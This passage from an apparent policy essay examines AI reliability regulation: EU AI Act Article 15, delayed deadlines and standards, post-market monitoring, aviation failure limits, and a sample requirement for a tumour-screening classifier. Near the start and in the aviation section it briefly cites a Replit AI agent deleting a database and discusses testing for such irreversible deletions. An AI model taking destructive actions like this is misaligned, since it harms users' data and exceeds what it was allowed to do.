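Collections of failures have the same weakness. Mondal and Bhardwaj list deployment cases from education, healthcare, software and law (28 in one place in the paper, 25 in another), and conclude that the gap between benchmarks and real-world usefulness is systematic. They sort the cases into three types of failure, and the first Epic sepsis model is one of their main examples. Their list shows that these failures occur in many fields, but not how common they are among all deployed systems. Patel, Crusco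 and colleagues instead searched for every published outside evaluation of one company's models, so they also found models that worked about as well as the company had reported.

Incidents are more useful as a source of new tests. Replit's engineers could recreate the situation with a copy of a database, give the agent the same instructions and run it 1,000 times. If it deleted the data in 20 runs, its estimated failure rate in that situation would be 2%, and the engineers could repeat the test after each change to the agent. They would still need records of ordinary use to find out how often users put the agent in that situation.

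## What laws require and how a requirement could be written

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be reliable. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment under EU product law (Annex I). *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) says that software for detecting skin cancer would probably be high-risk by the second route, since it is a medical device. The same reasoning applies to the tumour classifier.

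The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Most providers may assess their own systems, but some need an outside body to do it. Authorities can fine those who break the rules up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The main rule on reliability has five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 15* gives in full:

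1. Systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
3. Providers must state the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later ones.
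5. Systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

| Facet | Place in Article 15 |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | Paragraphs 1 and 3 |
| Shift robustness | Paragraph 4, if "errors" in the surroundings include new scanners or patients |
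| Adversarial robustness | Paragraph 5, under cybersecurity |
| Consistency | Paragraph 1, over the lifecycle rather than over repeated runs |
| Calibration and discrimination | Not mentioned |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Not mentioned |

The missing facets could still count as part of accuracy. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the Commission told the standards bodies that accuracy means a system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed", and not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. This definition is close to "perform as required" in NIST's definition of reliability. If a clinic uses the classifier's confidence to decide which scans a radiologist reads, badly wrong confidences would prevent the classifier from doing its task. Similarly, a system that sends unfamiliar scans to a radiologist has a fail-safe plan. But Article 15 doesn't require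 providers to measure either property, so a provider who reads it as a checklist could miss both.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the article sets two different standards for robustness: "appropriate" in paragraph 1 and "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Suppose an ensemble of five models loses slightly less accuracy at new hospitals than a single model but costs five times as much to run. The single model may meet the first standard, but it does not meet the second.

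They also note that the law applies to systems, while machine learning researchers mostly test models. A system can be more dependable than its model if a radiologist checks the model's doubtful cases, or less dependable if it stops working whenever the clinic loses its internet connection.

The act does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle" either. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, lists containers among the practices that support consistent performance. Containers package software so that it runs the same way on every computer, but they cannot keep its accuracy the same when a hospital's patients change.

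The act names no metrics, and Nolte and colleagues warn that providers may therefore pick flattering ones. For example, the classifier that misses 20 of 100 tumours could go on sale with a declared accuracy of 95.8%. Providers must justify their metrics in the technical documentation and report accuracy for relevant groups of people, but neither the act nor existing standards specify what counts as a good justification.

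Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the judgment about accuracy into four choices, and use skin-cancer detection as their example:

- The provider selects metrics. Because a missed melanoma is worse than a false alarm, it could multiply the penalty for a miss by some factor, but that assumes a death can be weighed against a clinic's time.
- The provider decides how to balance the metrics, either by combining them or by setting a separate minimum for each.
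- The provider chooses the test data and a method for estimating uncertainty. If one patient supplies several images, it may be better to keep them all on the same side of the split between training and test data. A test set can also have the right share of women and the right share of black patients, but too few black women to show how well the system works for them.
- The provider sets the level that counts as good enough. A system that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, while one that supports a general practitioner might not need to.

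The second choice can change which system wins. The F-score combines precision and recall into one number:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives recall more weight. The classifier that finds 80 of 100 tumours and raises 400 false alarms has an F-score of 0.276 when β is 1. A classifier that finds 28 of the tumours and raises 72 false alarms scores slightly higher, at 0.280. When β is 2, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.28. The provider's choice of β therefore determines which classifier scores higher, but a buyer who sees only the F-score cannot tell that the provider made this choice.

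Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work across so many uses. Their argument is convincing against one threshold for every high-risk system, but it does not rule out a threshold for one use, such as screening scans for tumours, where doctors already have views about how many missed cases they can accept. The researchers doubt that even task-specific standards will settle such questions, partly because European standards bodies usually avoid them.

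### Later dates and unfinished standards

Article 15 was originally due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to products a year later. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, including the tumour classifier. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay include late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

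A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a classifier before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a new copy in 2030 that no one had assessed under the article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit how Article 15 applies where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects, so a maker of medical classifiers can't yet be sure how much of the article will apply to it.

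Providers can meet the duty by following harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A provider who follows one is presumed to comply once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the areas where it has requested standards.

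The first of the main standards to be finished covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. It is due to take effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The accuracy and robustness standard, which matters most here, was a draft when the Serbian standards institute's comment period closed on 6 January 2026 (ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*). The cybersecurity standard went out for formal comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. A draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out in May.

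To save time, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the comment stage ends with a positive result. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. Comments from that stage will then be dealt with in the next version. For example, if someone objected that the accuracy standard ignored calibration, the first version could still be published without covering it.

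Meanwhile, providers can use existing international documents. The guide from aai-institute recommends ISO/IEC TS 4213, on metrics for classifiers, and the ISO/IEC TR 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks. These help a provider compute a measure, but not decide what score is good enough.

### Duties after sale

Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring a high-risk system after they sell it. They must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to judge whether it still complies (RGPD's *Article 72*). The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers who already monitor a product under other EU law, such as makers of medical devices, can add the new duties to their existing monitoring system (activeMind.legal's *Article 72*).

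Each provider needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template by February 2026. Under the Omnibus, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The European Union says this gives providers more flexibility to adapt monitoring to their organisation.

The flexibility could be a problem, because some kinds of monitoring can't detect the failures that matter. A provider could count the tumour classifier's alerts and complaints every month for years without learning how many tumours it missed. To find out, someone has to examine scans that the classifier cleared, as the English eye-screening evaluation did with a random 10%. Article 72 refers to data that hospitals "may" provide, so the plan also needs an agreement with each hospital about who collects these results.

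### Aviation and the American approach

Regulators of large aircraft set numerical limits on the probability of a failure. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ties each limit to the severity of the failure, and American guidance uses a similar scale.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Below about 1 in 100,000 |
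| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | Below about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Below about 1 in a billion |

This avoids the fault in the safety score for agents, where one deleted database could count the same as four skipped confirmations. A similar scale for an airline agent might allow a skipped minor confirmation in 1 task out of 100, but an irreversible deletion in only 1 out of 100,000. By the sample-size formula, showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets the deletion limit would take about 300,000 tests without a deletion. Denying the agent permission to delete anything would usually be easier.

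Aviation's numerical failure limits work best for parts such as valves and sensors, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. For flight software, regulators require a development process that becomes stricter with the severity of a failure, so the most critical software needs the most thorough reviews, documentation and tests. They do not ask manufacturers to show by testing that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, because they consider the probability of a software error impossible to estimate usefully. A tumour classifier is also software, but it fails often enough for a test to measure, so a numerical limit is more practical for it than for flight software.

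Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. In those rules, the Commission will have to reconcile Article 15's "appropriate" level of robustness with aviation's existing limits.

In the United States, NIST's framework is voluntary and lets the organisation that uses it choose the metrics and thresholds. The European rule also lets the provider choose both, but the provider must write down its reasons and can be fined if they are inadequate. Some American requirements are mandatory too. For example, a company that wanted to sell the tumour classifier in the United States would generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

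### One test or several

In its article for policymakers, CSET argued that a single technical specification or testing procedure for reliability would be a mistake. It recommended choosing the aspects of reliability that matter most for each use and deciding how to test each one, and it mentioned that the standards for the AI Act could do this. The experiment on more than 500 classifiers gives this approach some support, because among classifiers trained with the same method, a good score on one measure was usually a poor guide to the others.

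The article adds that if two measures are unrelated, developers may be able to improve one without harming the other, and so meet several minimums one at a time. This probably holds for many pairs, such as accuracy and calibration, but is less certain for accuracy and adversarial robustness.

Rabanser and colleagues want the thresholds for agents to rise with autonomy, which has the advantage of letting a company choose how to comply. If its agent falls short of the minimum for unsupervised refunds, the company can improve the agent or have an employee approve each refund.

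Measuring more than accuracy often costs little extra once the data exist. A provider can calculate recall, false alarms, calibration and the share of rejected images from the same 2,000 labelled scans. The expensive part is collecting scans from outside hospitals and establishing the right answers, which a provider must do even to measure accuracy alone reliably. Cost is still the most common objection to separate requirements. The European Union postponed its own rules partly because compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, and the Omnibus simplifies several duties for smaller companies.

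Setting a separate minimum for each facet of reliability makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing all five is only 77%. Regulators can reduce this risk by using larger samples or fewer tests, so it's worth leaving out any facet that the intended use doesn't depend on.

Providers can also game the measures. Nolte and colleagues worry that providers may choose flattering metrics, which is mainly a reason to specify the measures in advance, before anyone has seen the results. Developers could still tune a system to a fixed test, but this is harder when the test scans are hidden and chosen by someone other than the provider.

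A certificate may also give false assurance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that providers will comply superficially, reporting the scores that researchers use to compare models and paying little attention to the harm a model could do in a particular clinic. Requiring more tests would not prevent this. The first Epic sepsis model would have passed a minimum AUROC of 0.75 on the company's own figures, and more measures based on the same billing records would have given the same false assurance. A requirement therefore has to specify the outcome and the source of the data, as well as the score.

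Some of these problems are reasons to consider alternatives to performance tests:

- Process rules regulate how a company works. The finished European standard on quality management is of this kind, and so are aviation's rules for software. They can cover failures that no test anticipates, but a company can follow a careful process and still aim at the wrong target, as Epic arguably did with its first sepsis model.
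- Liability makes a company pay for harm. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability counts software as a product. The prospect of paying damages gives a provider a reason to look for weaknesses that regulators have not thought of. It works less well when victims cannot identify the cause. A patient whose tumour comes to light two years after a clear scan may never learn that a classifier missed it.
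- Staged release starts with a few users and expands if the results are good. The AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, and the Omnibus extended this option to products such as medical devices. A first stage with 2,000 patients can expose slow connections and rejected photographs, but it will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases.

Each of these alternatives still needs a performance test. A court needs evidence of what a classifier could do, and a hospital needs a rule for when to move from one stage to the next. The stronger case is for combining the alternatives with testing, using tests for failures common enough to measure and other safeguards, such as limited permissions, for rare ones.

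### A requirement for the tumour classifier

The following requirement covers one use of the tumour classifier. Its thresholds are illustrative, and doctors and patients would need to help set the real ones.

The requirement begins with the operating conditions, which Pan and colleagues consider essential to any claim of reliability. The classifier reads screening scans of adults from six named scanner models, and about 1% of the scans contain a tumour. It flags a scan, clears it or rejects it as unsuitable. A radiologist reads the flagged and rejected scans, but nobody reads the cleared ones except for a random sample. Staff see the classifier's result but not its confidence. Approval lasts for a year and lapses earlier if the provider changes the model or the hospital changes its scanners or its rules for referring patients.

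| Facet | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Above 90% at each test hospital | A missed tumour is unlikely to get a second look |
| False alarms | Below 5% of healthy scans at each test hospital | Radiologists have limited time |
| Rejected scans | Below 5% of suitable scans at each test hospital | The provider could otherwise raise recall by rejecting difficult scans |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Rejects over 90% of unsuitable scans | The classifier might otherwise clear a scan it cannot read |
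| Consistency | Gives the same result when it reads the same file twice | The check is cheap |
| Overall accuracy | None | A classifier that never finds a tumour would score 99% |
| Shift robustness ratio | None | Minimums at outside hospitals cover it directly |
| Calibration | None | Nobody uses the confidence |
| Adversarial robustness | None | Scans come straight from the hospital's scanners, and few people have a motive to alter them |

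The last two omissions depend on the operating conditions. If the software displayed a 3% chance of a tumour, a doctor might act on that number, so the requirement would also need to set a minimum for calibration. If patients could upload scans to support an insurance claim, adversarial robustness would matter too. Since Article 15 requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", the provider should record why it considers them unnecessary here. The software would still need ordinary protection against intruders in the hospital's network.

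Each minimum applies separately at every hospital, so good results at some hospitals cannot make up for a bad one elsewhere.

For the test, the assessor picks four hospitals that supplied no training data, with scanners from at least two makers. Each hospital supplies one scan from each of 200 patients with tumours and 2,000 without. The tumours must include those that doctors diagnosed within a year of a scan that looked clear at the time, because a test limited to tumours that radiologists spotted would leave out the hardest cases.

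A classifier that truly missed 10% of tumours would miss about 20 of the 200. It would miss 12 or fewer only 3% of the time, so a limit of 12 misses shows with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%. (The corresponding limit for false alarms is 83 in 2,000.) Better classifiers pass more often:

| True share of tumours missed | Chance of passing the recall test at one hospital | Chance of passing at all four |
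|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 97% |
| 4% | 94% | 78% |
| 5% | 80% | 40% |
| 10% | 3% | Almost none |

In practice, a provider would need a classifier that misses only about 3% of tumours to count on passing. If a regulator considered this too strict, it could ask for more scans, so that more classifiers with a 5% miss rate would pass while the minimum stayed the same.

The test set contains far more tumours than a clinic would see, so the assessor should not use it to calculate precision. With 95% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate, precision would be 70% in the test but only about 19% in the clinic.

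Testing the classifier at four hospitals is not enough to show that it will work at a fifth. If it worked badly at one in five hospitals, a test at four randomly chosen hospitals would miss the problem 41% of the time. Each new hospital should therefore first test the classifier on 50 of its own tumour scans and a month of ordinary ones, without using the results in patient care. If the classifier misses more than 5 of the 50, the hospital should not switch it on. This rule would have about a 95% chance of rejecting a classifier that misses 20% of tumours, and it would almost always pass one that misses 4%.

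After that, radiologists read a random 10% of the cleared scans, mixed with flagged ones so that they don't know which are which. Suppose the hospital takes 2,000 scans a month, of which about 20 contain tumours. If the classifier misses 4% of them, the radiologists should find about one missed tumour a year in the sample. The classifier is suspended if they find six in any twelve months. A classifier that missed 10% of tumours would reach six in a given year only about 4% of the time, so this rule detects only a serious decline.

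Checking a 10% sample of cleared scans is also slow. If recall suddenly fell to 50%, radiologists would find about one missed tumour a month in the sample. They would take around six months to reach the trigger, and by then the classifier would have missed about 60 tumours. If they read half the cleared scans instead, they would reach the trigger in five or six weeks, after about 12 missed tumours, but they would have to read about 900 more scans a month. A reasonable compromise is to read half for the first three months and after any change to the scanners, and 10% otherwise. Counting flagged scans would not be an adequate substitute, because most flags are false alarms. With a 3.5% false-alarm rate, the fall in recall would reduce the monthly total only from about 88 to 79, which is within the normal variation.

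A hospital that reaches the trigger switches the classifier off, and radiologists go back to reading every scan. They also reread the scans that the classifier cleared since the last satisfactory check, starting with the most recent. The provider must tell the other hospitals within a day. If a second hospital reaches the trigger in the same year, the provider withdraws that version everywhere until a corrected version passes the full test on new scans.
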